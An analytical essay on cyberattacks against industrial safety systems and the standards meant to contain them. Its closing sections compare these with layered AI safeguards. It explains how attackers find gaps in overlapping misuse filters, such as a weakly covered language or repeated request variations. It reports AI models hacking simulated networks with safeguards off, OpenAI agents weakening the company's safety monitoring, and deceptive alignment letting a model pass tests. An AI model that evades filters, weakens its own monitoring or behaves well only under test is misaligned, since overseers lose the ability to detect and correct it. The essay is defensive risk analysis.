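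Langner argued in 2013 that attacks on physical equipment do not require a state's resources. He agreed that Stuxnet was specific to Natanz but considered its tactics generic, and expected the roughly 30 countries with offensive cyber programmes to copy them. He estimated that more than half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding it, which suggests that an attacker who doesn't mind being noticed could spend far less.

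Dragos was writing about reusing a piece of malware and Langner about reusing a method, and both views have held up fairly well. There is no public report of Triton reprogramming the safety controllers of a second plant, but the attack on the food producer apparently needed a far smaller budget than Stuxnet. Profero, which handled the response, attributes that attack to a group directed by the Iranian state, so it doesn't prove that private groups can do the same.

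The Polish attack reached 30 sites because it needed no knowledge of what each site did with its power. Stuxnet needed so much knowledge of its target that it could work at only one plant. So far, attackers have been able to hit many sites at once or to break machinery, but not both.

### How AI has changed the cost

Langner also predicted that the method behind Stuxnet could "ultimately be implemented in algorithms". AI can now do some of this work, and the best evidence is for the first stage, getting through a company's network.

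*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, describes a test on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the network had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429.

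The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. The attackers behind Triton spent at least a year getting from the office network to the safety controllers, partly because they had to avoid detection, so the times aren't directly comparable. Still, a few hundred dollars is very little for work that used to need a skilled team.

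Despite its name, Zero Energy is an office network, not a plant. The AI Security Institute also has a simulation, Cooling Tower, that focuses on industrial equipment. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model failed Cooling Tower in April 2026. But the model got stuck among the ordinary computers, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial ones. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, also from the institute, reports that a newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network was small and undefended, and the model started with access to it.

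In an earlier experiment, in the summer of 2025, researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude Sonnet 4 reproduce attacks on a realistic simulation of a water treatment plant so that defenders could test their measures. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives the laboratory's estimate that this took three hours instead of several weeks. The researchers had built some of the tools for the model, and reproducing attacks is easier than devising a new one for an unfamiliar plant.

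Specialists disagree about whether AI lowers the skill an attacker needs or only saves time. At the S4x26 industrial security conference in early 2026, Jimmy Wylie of Dragos described trying to recreate a known piece of industrial malware with AI assistants. According to IIoT World, the assistants handled specialised industrial protocols poorly, and an attacker would still have needed a test rig and an understanding of the target. The conclusion was that AI speeds up existing methods without reducing the expertise an attacker needs.

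That test predates the models that beat Zero Energy, and later evidence suggests otherwise. In September, the security company Forescout used Claude to adapt an attack on one industrial controller so that it worked on another. Dragos had expected the need for this kind of adaptation to keep Triton from spreading. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the researchers saw a lower barrier for attackers, but also large obstacles to adapting attacks without human guidance.

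Real attackers have begun to use AI in this way too. In August 2026, five American agencies warned that intruders were using AI-written programs against Siemens controllers, including some made for safety functions. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes AI as "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required". The agencies judged that the intruders were probably still scouting and preparing, and reported no physical damage.

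An intruder who broke into the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, relied on Claude for planning and building tools. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examined more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them AI-written attack programs. Help Net Security reports that the intruder was looking for data to steal until Claude identified a gateway to the plant's industrial equipment as a valuable target. The attempt to guess the gateway's passwords failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder saw anything behind it.

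Help Net Security goes too far in concluding that the model supplied exactly the knowledge whose scarcity has kept such attacks rare. Recognising a gateway on a network is useful to an intruder, who would still need to know much more to work out which change to a plant will destroy a compressor. Public tests have hardly examined whether AI can work out where in a particular process the loss of a trip would cause damage.

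The 1-in-67,000 figure is based on ten years in which few people had both the access and the engineering knowledge to cause a disaster. AI has already made access easier. If it also supplies the engineering knowledge, attackers may no longer have to choose between reaching many plants and damaging machinery, and the past decade's record of few disasters will be a poor guide to the next decade.

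## How plants and safety standards responded

Safety engineers had some warning before Triton. In 2003 the Slammer worm, which was not aimed at industry, reached the control network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and, according to Siemens, disabled a safety monitoring system for nearly five hours. By 2010 many companies had replaced stand-alone safety systems with ones linked to their normal control systems. Process Engineering's *Open to cyber attack* (2010) explained that this made configuration, training and support cheaper, but that the use of ordinary commercial technology had made security weaknesses a critical problem.

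In 2011 LOGIIC, a partnership between oil and gas companies and the US Department of Homeland Security, studied how connecting a safety instrumented system (SIS) to a control network affects security. Dragos, which cited the study after Triton, reports that LOGIIC distinguished three ways of connecting them, two of which are equivalent against an attack like Triton. The important difference is whether a barrier separates the SIS from the control network, because without one an intruder in the control network can attack the SIS directly, as happened at Petro Rabigh in 2017.

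### What the standards require

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, added two security requirements. Cusimano and Gale (2018), in *Addressing the Security Requirements in Functional Safety Standard IEC 61511-1:2016*, explain that a plant must assess the security risks to its safety instrumented system and every device connected to it, then make the design resilient to them. The assessment has to cover threats, weaknesses, consequences and likelihood, from design through to maintenance. For guidance, the standard refers engineers to three other documents, which total 479 pages. The standard doesn't forbid putting control and safety systems on one network, as Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* (2018) pointed out after Triton.

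One of the three documents is TR84.00.09, from the International Society of Automation (ISA). ISA published the first edition in 2013, before the standard required an assessment. The 2017 edition also covered alarms and interlocks. According to Control Global, it has an annex that compares network designs with typical threats, and engineers can use this annex to argue for a security budget. Another document is part of IEC 62443, the main series of standards on industrial security. The series divides a plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which connect the zones.

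| Document | Subject | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Parent standard for safety systems | Second edition (2010); vote on the third closed on 13 November |
| IEC 61511 | Safety systems in process plants | 2016 edition, amended in 2017 |
| TR84.00.09 | Security of safety systems | 2024 edition |
| IEC 62443, part 2-1 | Running a plant's security programme | 2024 edition |
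| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the European Union | Applies from 20 January 2027 |

IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industries, has changed more slowly than the security guidance it cites. It still refers engineers to the 2010 edition of IEC 62443-2-1, although a newer edition with a different structure has replaced it.

The 61508 Association expects the third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). The new edition's security requirements apply only to the hazard and risk analysis (IEC, 2026). IEC's 2025 draft, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised actions in that analysis. If they find a foreseeable threat, the draft calls it "essential" to take measures but leaves the choice to IEC 62443.

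This division makes sense because the second edition has been in force for 16 years, and detailed rules against hacking would have become outdated in that time. The drawback is that a safety certificate is little evidence of security. The controllers at Petro Rabigh were certified up to SIL 3, yet they accepted new programs without checking who had sent them.

The EU's Machinery Regulation goes further for the equipment it covers, mainly machines such as robots and presses. Manufacturers will have to design safety controls to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Machines must also record changes to their safety software, and each record must remain available for five years. The regulation applies only to machines newly placed on the market and to older machines that are substantially modified. VDE's *Security aspects related to functional safety of safety-related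 control systems* (2025), the German edition of an international specification, identifies which parts of IEC 62443 matter for safety controls.

### Safety levels and security levels

Engineers choose a safety integrity level (SIL) by working backward from the accident rate they can tolerate. Suppose the refinery faces one demand every ten years and its owner accepts one unprotected event in 20,000 years. The probability of failure on demand then has to be 0.0005 or lower, which is in the SIL 3 band.

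IEC 62443 also has four levels, but they describe the attacker that a zone's defences should withstand.

| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Someone who breaks the rules casually or by accident |
| SL 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods, general skills and few resources |
| SL 3 | An attacker with sophisticated methods, knowledge of industrial systems and moderate resources |
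| SL 4 | The same, with extensive resources and strong motivation |

Engineers pick a target level for each zone and then choose measures under seven headings, such as verifying users' identities, protecting programs from alteration and restricting the flow of data. The standard distinguishes the target from the level a product can reach and the level the installed system achieves.

Unlike a safety integrity level (SIL), a security level (SL) doesn't correspond to a failure rate. Moving from SIL 2 to SIL 3 makes failure about ten times less likely, but there is no such factor between SL 2 and SL 3. Engineers also can't multiply the security levels of two barriers, as they do the failure probabilities of two independent safety layers, because one stolen password may open both. A security level doesn't indicate how often attackers will try, and it can drop as soon as someone discovers a flaw.

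The definitions also assume that attackers with few resources lack sophisticated methods. That is becoming less true as AI makes sophisticated break-ins cheaper.

A safety integrity level (SIL), like a security level, rests partly on evidence of good practice. The draft of IEC 61508 leaves systematic failures out of the measured failure rate, but it lets engineers claim the target failure probability if they have met all of the standard's requirements. But engineers have failure data for the hardware behind a SIL and no comparable data for a security level.

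### Design measures and what they restore

| Measure | Assumption it restores | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate safety network | Control and protection fail independently | Someone brings in an infected laptop or USB stick |
| One-way data link | Control and protection fail independently | The same |
| Keyswitch with an alarm | The program stays as tested | Staff ignore the alarm, or an attacker waits for an authorised change |
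| Signed programs | The program stays as tested | An attacker gets hold of the signing key |
| Write-protect switch on a sensor | Sensors err but do not deceive | Someone leaves the switch off after maintenance |
| Relief valve or mechanical overspeed trip | One layer still works when an attacker causes the demand | The attack exceeds what the device can handle |

The security of a separate network depends on the rules for the computers that engineers connect to it. After Triton, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) passed on Schneider Electric's advice that computers used for programming should never connect to any other network. Dragos adds that complete separation has a drawback, because the normal control system can no longer use readings from the safety sensors.

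A one-way link keeps those readings available. It typically has a light source on the safety side and only a light detector on the other, so nothing can travel back. FireEye recommended such a link for plants that need to pass data between the two systems. Dragos also describes read-only firewalls, which let readings out and block attempts to reprogram the controller. But these firewalls are computers, so an attacker may find a weakness in them. Engineers also have to walk to the programming computer to make a change, because it is behind the firewall.

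Schneider Electric's advice included showing an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller's key is in the PROGRAM position. Operators at the Saudi plant reportedly cleared such an alert routinely, so plants also need a rule that someone must find out who turned the key and why. A switch that physically blocks changes gives stronger protection than the Triconex key, because software only reads that key's position.

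To sign a program, an engineer's computer calculates a code from the program and a secret key. The controller checks the code and rejects the program if anyone has altered it. Newer Triconex controllers use a related safeguard, in which the controller and the programming computer verify each other's identity. Neither method helps much if an intruder controls the computer that holds the key. Keeping the signing key on a card held by a second engineer would make the attack harder.

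Relief valves and mechanical overspeed trips have no program for an attacker to change. In a relief valve, a spring holds a disc closed until gas pressure lifts it. A mechanical overspeed trip has a spring-loaded weight in the turbine's shaft. When the shaft turns too fast, the weight moves outward and strikes a lever, which shuts the steam valve.

Mechanical safety devices have limits too. Engineers size a relief valve for particular causes, such as one control valve stuck open, and an attacker might open several valves at once. Many relief valves may also share a flare system that can't handle them all discharging at the same time. Some hazards, such as the wrong mixture of chemicals, don't produce a pressure or speed that a spring can respond to in time. Many plants have also replaced mechanical overspeed trips with electronic ones, which are more accurate and easier to test. An intermediate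 option is a logic controller built from fixed circuits without software. *The drift of industrial control systems to pseudo security* (Donnelly, Abuhmida and Tubb, 2022) mentions a Yokogawa product of this kind for very high-pressure pipes.

### The case for integrated systems

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) describes a range of designs. At one end, the control and safety systems share nothing. The intermediate designs, from least to most integrated, use a simple data link, a shared network, and a shared engineering workstation. At the other end, one controller runs both programs. Suppliers can get certification under IEC 61508 for all of these designs. The association called complete separation a "legacy concept" and found integrated systems increasingly common, though combining both functions in one controller was still rare.

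Cost is the most obvious attraction of integration. In *Integrated but separate*, an article in a magazine published by the manufacturer ABB, Prew argues that integration affects the cost of design, engineering and later changes over a system's whole life. Operators also get all their data in one place. In *Sustainable cybersecurity architecture for safety instrumented systems*, which the manufacturer Emerson distributes, Diaz and Peixoto add that a fully separated system needs extra upkeep to stay secure.

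There is also a safety argument for integrating control and safety systems. A buyer who combines products from two suppliers hopes that they don't share weaknesses, while a supplier of an integrated system can examine common causes of failure directly, build in different hardware and software, and have an outside body check the result. This approach works well against accidental faults but less well against an intruder with access to a workstation that programs both systems.

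Donnelly and colleagues want a safety instrumented system (SIS) to have its own power supply, cables, sensors, valves, logic controller and memory. Their paper relies on historical comparisons, including Roman aqueducts, and doesn't show that plants with integrated control and safety systems suffer more attacks. But The 61508 Association also accepts that cyber risk rises with integration, and it had little reason to exaggerate that risk because its guidance is meant to help plants use integrated systems.

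An ABB manager explains in Chemical Engineering that plants making batches of different products favor safety systems whose trip points adjust to the recipe. This convenience can be risky, because an intruder in the control system may be able to change any trip point that the control system can change. Fixed outer limits in the safety controller would contain the damage, unless the intruder could reprogram that controller.

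Plants can get much of the benefit of shared data just by sending readings out of the safety instrumented system (SIS). This does not require programming the SIS and the control system from the same computer, which is the part of integration that would have most helped the Triton attackers.

### Reviewing a hazard study for safeguards that can be hacked

Plants with dangerous processes usually have a hazard study. A team goes through the plant section by section, asks what would happen if a pressure, level or flow were too high or too low, and lists causes, consequences and safeguards. Cusimano and Gale describe a security version in six phases:

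1. Agree on the scope.
2. Visit the site and record what connects to the SIS.
3. Analyse the weaknesses found there.
4. Hold a workshop that works out how an attacker could cause accidents from the hazard study, then scores severity and likelihood.
5. Report the risks in order of importance.
6. Carry out the improvements.

The likelihood scores are the weak point. Cusimano and Gale argue that the chance of a deliberate attack can be estimated, and they split it into threat and vulnerability, an approach Cox criticised in terrorism analysis. They also acknowledge that no database of cyberattack frequencies exists, so the scores mainly compare one scenario with another. Plants can use them to decide what to fix first, but not to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

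Edward Marszal and Jim McGlone, of the engineering consultancy Kenexis, developed a review that avoids the problem. For each scenario in the hazard study, the team asks whether someone could trigger the cause through a computer and, if so, whether they could also disable every safeguard that way. An operator's response to an alarm counts as hackable because the alarm comes from a computer.

| Accident | Cause | Safeguards | Result |
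|---|---|---|---|
| Vessel bursts | Controller opens the feed valve too far | Alarm, SIS, relief valve | The relief valve can't be hacked |
| Tank overflows | Controller keeps the inlet open | Alarm, SIS | Everything can be hacked |
| Pipe joint leaks | Corrosion | Gas detector | An attacker can't cause it remotely |

In these invented examples, only the tank needs action. The team could add an overflow pipe that drains to a safe place or a float that closes the inlet mechanically. If neither is practical, the team sets a security level for the equipment according to how bad the accident would be.

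The review is quick because it reuses the plant's existing hazard studies, but it can miss the accidents they leave out. These studies usually omit accidents that require several unrelated failures at once, which an attacker can cause deliberately. The team must therefore check that the relief valve in the first row could handle the flow from all the valves an intruder might open at once, not just the one in the study.

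### Consequence-driven engineering

Idaho National Laboratory, where the Aurora test took place, developed a more thorough method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. It starts from the assumption that a determined attacker will get in. In the refinery, the four phases might go like this:

1. **Choose the consequences.** Managers and engineers list the few events the company could not tolerate, such as a burst vessel, and rank them by factors such as injuries, cost and length of outage.
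2. **Map what each event depends on.** The team traces the equipment, software, suppliers, documents and people involved, including who can load a safety program and where the drawings are stored.
3. **Plan the attack.** Specialists work out what an attacker would need to know, where that information is, how they would get access and what they would have to change.
4. **Break the plan.** Engineers look first for a physical change that makes the event impossible. If they can't find one, they add barriers or detection at steps the attacker can't avoid.

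For the burst vessel, the best fix might be a feed pump that can't produce more than 30 bar. Even if the attacker took over every computer on the site, they couldn't then burst the vessel by pumping. Heat or a chemical reaction could still raise the pressure, so the team would have to repeat the exercise for those causes.

The third phase can reveal scenarios that an ordinary hazard study leaves out, but it takes specialists and a lot of time, so a plant can do it only for a few events. An early pilot at the utility Florida Power & Light showed that a company could carry out the process, but nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much it reduces risk.

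### Tests and adoption

Some of the best evidence on these measures comes from tests that the research institute SRI International ran for LOGIIC in 2020. The testers examined whether an intruder could change the settings of safety sensors and valves through the computer that manages them. Tinnel and Cochrane report in *Getting to the HART of the Matter* that the sample included nine instruments and four makes of SIS. The testers assumed the attacker had an insider's help, and also showed that doctored software from a supplier could take over the management computer.

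The attacks worked in all four rounds of testing. The testers could alter a device's settings without detection, which in some cases could create unsafe conditions. Tinnel and Lindqvist (2021), in *Project 12 Safety Instrumentation Final Report*, compare the protections:

| Protection | Result |
|---|---|
| Physical write-protect switch on the device | Blocked all unauthorised changes, but only a third of the devices had one |
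| Password or other software lock on the device | Bypassed with little effort |
| Blocking by the SIS | Stopped some changes |
| SIS between computer and device, with blocking off | No better than a direct connection |

IEC 61511 requires write protection on all SIS devices, but a plant could meet that requirement with a software lock that an attacker can easily bypass. The SIS can block write commands instead, but the usual communication protocol doesn't distinguish commands that change a device's special features from commands that read them. A SIS that blocks one kind therefore also blocks the other, and operators lose part of the device's status display.

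The sample was small and included only manufacturers that agreed to take part, so the one-third figure can't be applied to the whole industry. The protocol's weaknesses are more general, because all nine instruments shared them. A secure version of the protocol for use over ordinary networks appeared in 2020.

There is much less evidence on adoption. The German process industry association NAMUR's *NA163 IT Security Risk Assessment for Safety-Related PCT Equipment has been revised* (2024) calls NAMUR's assessment method the reference for plant operators and authorities, but gives no figures to support this. The 2024 revision extended the method to systems in which control and safety share a controller or programming computer, which suggests that NAMUR's members use such systems. None of the controllers attacked in Poland in 2025 had signature checking switched on, even where their firmware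 supported it. No public survey seems to show how many plants have carried out the security risk assessment that IEC 61511 has required since 2016.

Incident counts can't yet show which security measures work. No accident is publicly known to have resulted from a cyberattack on a safety system, so plants with good security and plants with none have the same accident record.

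## What the cases imply for AI safeguards

Companies that build large AI models surround them with layers of protection and measure how often those layers fail. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, run filters that flag harmful requests and answers, and use monitors to check what the model does. The filters and monitors are usually AI models too. Several writers on AI safety compare these layers with the protection in a nuclear plant or a refinery. If the comparison holds, AI safeguards are like the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh in that their failure rate in ordinary use is a poor guide to how they perform when somebody is trying to get past them.

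### How developers argue that a model is safe enough

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the layered safeguards that most of the industry now uses. A filter checks each request, and the software sends riskier ones to a more restricted mode. Other programs constrain and check the answer and validate each action before the model takes it, while testers keep attacking the whole system. The evidence that these safeguards work comes mainly from those tests, and few of the layers offer a guarantee.

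Some developers publish how often their models take unwanted actions. Anthropic reported in 2026 that certain actions of this kind by its model Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. The actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, and the company found none that were overtly malicious. Developers also assess a model by comparing it with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had assessed as posing very low alignment risk, meaning risk from the model's own behaviour. Engineers reason in much the same way when they replace a part with an equivalent one, though Anthropic doesn't draw the parallel. Any mistake in the first assessment then carries over to the second.

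The most ambitious form of argument is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and note that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) outlines two kinds for misuse. The developer can show that the model lacks the ability to help with a serious attack or, if the model has that ability, argue that the safeguards keep the risk tolerably low.

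*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through the second kind. It argues that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of large-scale harm above a set threshold, and it allows the developer a month to notice a growing risk and respond. The month is an arbitrary placeholder, but including it improves on the industrial formulas, which have no term for an attacker who gets better.

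Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but too little of the method. In aviation, a safety case covers decisions from an aircraft's first design until it is scrapped. AI developers mostly write safety cases about the finished model, and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Feakins and colleagues reply that an aircraft engine is safe because of how engineers designed it, and that tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument.

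### Multiplied miss rates and typical inputs

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states the arithmetic behind layering. If layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$ and the layers fail independently, the attack gets past all of them with probability

$$\prod_i m_i$$

Multiplying failure probabilities is how a relief valve behind the refinery's safety instrumented system (SIS) was credited with reducing risk a hundredfold. Dung and Mai (2025) give a more extreme example in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures were perfectly correlated. They cite OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that appeal to layered protection, or defence in depth, though a company can favour layers without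 believing the multiplied figure.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also recommends several independent layers of safeguards, and compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing. Those layers are so different that a mutation that helps a virus evade a vaccine is unlikely to help it survive soap. The report warns that defence in depth is unlikely to be enough on its own, because it concentrates on accidents and malfunctions.

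Developers also borrow from reliability engineering when they test a safeguard on a sample of typical inputs and treat the result as its failure rate. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to applying methods that assume random failures to these systems. Software failures are systematic and persist until the design changes. This suggests that a filter's 1% miss rate is not equivalent to a valve's 1% failure rate. The valve can fail unpredictably on any demand, whereas a filter that gives the same answer to the same input will miss the same inputs every time. Its measured miss rate therefore depends as much on the choice of test inputs as on the filter.

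### Two filters that each miss 1%

Suppose a developer runs two filters in a row, and each misses 1% of harmful requests in testing. The chance that a request passes both is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses, given that the first missed})$$

If the misses are independent, the second factor is also 1%, and together the filters miss 0.01%, or one request in 10,000. If both filters miss exactly the same requests, the second factor is 100% and the second filter adds nothing. The common-cause formula from the refinery example covers the cases in between. Nobody seems to have measured a common-cause share for AI filters, so the middle rows use the two shares from that example.

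| Share of misses with a common cause | Requests that pass both filters |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.06% |
| 15% | 0.16% |
| 100% | 1% |

There are good reasons to expect some overlap. Two filters may have learned from similar examples, or be versions of the same model. They may also find the same requests difficult. *Data Governance* notes, for instance, that a model's alignment can vary with the language. Suppose that 1% of the harmful requests in the test are in a language neither filter handles well, and that each filter misses half of those and about 0.5% of the rest. Each still misses 1% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each language, the two together miss

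$$0.01 \times 0.5^2 + 0.99 \times 0.005^2 \approx 0.0025$$

or 0.25%, which is 25 times the figure from simple multiplication.

An attacker who writes only in the difficult language does much better than that average. Each request has a one in four chance of getting past both filters, and with ten different requests there is about a 94% chance that at least one gets through. The test average no longer applies, even though the filters are unchanged, because the attacker's requests are not a fair sample.

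Even truly independent filters would not solve the problem. If together they miss 0.01% of attempts, someone who submits 10,000 random variations has a 63% chance of finding one that works. The attacker can then reuse or share that variation, and it will get through every time until the developer closes the gap. Developers can make the search harder by blocking accounts that repeatedly set off the filters. A low miss rate gives them more time to do so, but it does not mean that the filters stop 99.99% of attacks.

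Overlap also affects which second filter to choose. If a second filter with a 1% miss rate shares half its misses with the first, the pair misses 0.5%. A much weaker filter that misses 10%, independently of the first, brings the total down to 0.1%. Dung and Mai recommend applying similar reasoning when choosing which safety techniques to research. They compared seven training and design techniques with seven conditions under which such techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions affect several techniques at once. One condition is a developer's unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety, which could weaken every layer at the same time. Their analysis is theoretical and leaves out monitoring, which they consider promising partly because it works so differently from the techniques they compared.

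Copying a safeguard helps even less than copying a pressure sensor, because identical copies of a filter will usually give the same wrong answer, while identical sensors at least wear out at different times. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) compares AI with nuclear power and finds that redundant hardware is a poor model for software. A telecoms engineer interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wants one AI system to produce a program and another to produce the safeguards around it, for the same reason that companies don't let developers test their own code. The two systems may still have been trained on much the same text, so this probably reduces the errors they share without eliminating them.

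### The argument for a security mindset

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that safety needs the habits of computer security. It starts with a program that accepts a kilobyte of input, which allows about $10^{2400}$ possible inputs. If $10^{100}$ of them make the program misbehave, trying a billion random inputs a second would not find one before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program may find one in an afternoon.

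Yudkowsky adds that an adversary matters less than strong selection for a particular outcome, which can push a system into states its designers never considered, whether or not anyone intends harm.

The dialogue also argues against adding more and more layers. A designer hides a password file behind an encryption key, then hides that key behind another, up to seven. But an attacker who has found two of the keys has probably found a way to read the disk directly, so the seventh key's security isn't independent of the first two. It is better to store only a hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check a password but can't turn back into one. The system then no longer relies on nobody being able to read the file. The feed pump that can't produce more than 30 bar similarly protects the refinery's vessel even if the controller is compromised.

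Yudkowsky accepts extra layers as a fallback but wants a main defence that should work by itself, "not a series of weaker fences". Current AI safeguards look very much like such a series. Dung and Mai defend them by arguing that no single technique is dependable enough, and quote the *International AI Safety Report*'s finding that no current method reliably prevents even overtly unsafe outputs. Both positions can be right, because layers may be the best protection available and still deserve much less confidence than multiplying their miss rates would suggest.

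### Accidents and attacks as one problem

System-safety researchers reach a similar conclusion. In *Systems thinking for safety and security*, Young and Leveson (2013) proposed STPA-Sec, a method in which analysts begin with the losses they can't accept, then work out which system states could lead to those losses and which controls are supposed to prevent those states. They consider who or what might cause the losses only after that. The aim is to change the structure that makes a loss possible instead of guessing at every threat.

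Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has argued for decades that reliable parts don't make a safe system. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) illustrates this with the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands. During a restart, a chemical used to warm the reactor reacted unexpectedly with the catalyst, and gas built up. The protection system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as designed, but this also trapped the gas. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded. No protective device had failed. Earlier tests had shown that the chemical and the catalyst did not react, but the catalyst's composition had since changed, and nobody had repeated the tests.

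Test results for an AI model could similarly go out of date when the developer updates the model or customers connect it to new tools. Leveson doesn't apply the example to AI safeguards, but *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the underlying method to frontier AI. Mylius found that the method can identify causes of harm that unstructured analysis may miss, and noted that the companies had not described in detail any structured way of finding hazards.

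The evidence for these methods is still thin. Nourian and Madnick (2015), in *A Systems Theoretic Approach to the Security Threats in Cyber Physical Systems*, concluded that such an analysis, done while engineers were still designing the system, could have dealt with the weaknesses Stuxnet exploited. But they already knew how the attack worked. Leveson, who invented one of the methods, reports a single fairer comparison, at a fertiliser plant. An experienced team produced 436 recommendations with the usual hazard study but missed a valve problem that contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, which didn't know about the fire, then used Leveson's method.

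Khlaaf also prefers system-level analysis but distinguishes safety, which means preventing a system from harming its surroundings, from security, which means protecting the system against outside threats. A list of threats to a model may therefore leave out the harm that the model does when nobody attacks it. The distinction helps in deciding what to analyse, but a misuse filter involves both safety and security, because someone who defeats the filter can use the model to cause harm.

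### The objection that training has no adversary

In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) rejects the comparison with computer security for the central task of giving a model good values. Pope argues that most fields aren't like security and that machine learning is especially unlike it. Researchers can often swap neighbouring layers of a neural network, or add together the changes from two rounds of training, and still have a working model, whereas equivalent changes would usually ruin an encryption system.

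Pope's main argument is that a 99% success rate can last in AI training but not in security. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But if a training technique gives a model good values 99% of the time, the rate will stay at 99%, because the training process will not adapt to defeat the technique. Pope considers this very close to a full solution.

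The argument is sound but limited, and it gives a reason why calculations that assume random failures may suit training better than filters. Whether a technique that works 99% of the time is nearly a solution depends on how often developers use it and how bad a failure would be. With a 1% chance of failure in each of 100 independent training runs, the chance of at least one failure would be about 63%.

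Pope concedes that users who try to trick a released model are adversaries, and that a misaligned model would be one too, if training produced it. He denies that this future possibility makes today's research adversarial, and thinks the goal should be to avoid creating a hostile intelligence. Yudkowsky shares that goal but expects it to be much harder to achieve.

Whether a search can cause trouble without an attacker directing it remains in dispute. Training is a search for whatever earns a high score. If developers reward a model for answers that a filter accepts, training may find harmful answers that the filter misses, even though nobody intends harm. Pope's point would then be true of the training process but not of the filter. This suggests a practical rule that neither writer proposes: a filter's measured miss rate deserves more trust if the filter wasn't used to train the model it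 checks.

### Limits of the industrial comparison

The table compares the SIS from the refinery example with a typical misuse filter. No single source makes the whole comparison.

| | Refinery SIS | Filter on an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous condition | Pressure above a fixed limit | Depends on meaning and context |
| Demands | One in ten years | Possibly thousands a day |
| Source of the failure rate | Records of hardware failures | Tests on sample requests |
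| Safe state | Feed valve closed | Refusal, a weaker model or a pause |
| Possible adversary | An intruder in the network | Any user, perhaps the model itself |

The number of failures depends on the number of demands as well as the miss rate. If users send 10,000 harmful requests a day, two filters that together miss 0.01% let through one a day, and filters that miss 1% let through 100. Most of these would probably do little damage, since a single answer rarely causes a disaster. But a miss rate that would be excellent for a refinery can't by itself show that an AI service is safe. Khlaaf proposes that developers define the conditions a system is meant to work in, as makers of self-driving cars do, because nobody can list all the hazards of a model that people use for so many purposes.

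Attacking a filter also takes much less access than the attack at Petro Rabigh did, because anyone with an account can send it requests. OpenAI planned safeguards for its Astra model against two routes to severe harm, one of which is malicious users. The company also monitors both the model's reasoning and its actions, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had in some cases weakened the company's safety monitoring.

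Industrial equipment such as a corroded valve doesn't behave differently on the day of a proof test, but an AI model might. Feakins and colleagues include deceptive alignment as a hazard in their case study, meaning that a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Tests of such a model could give reassuring results for the same reason that a reprogrammed safety controller can pass routine checks. The misbehaviour that Anthropic reported shows little sign of deceptive alignment, although the company's evidence comes from the kind of monitoring that a deceptive model would try to satisfy.

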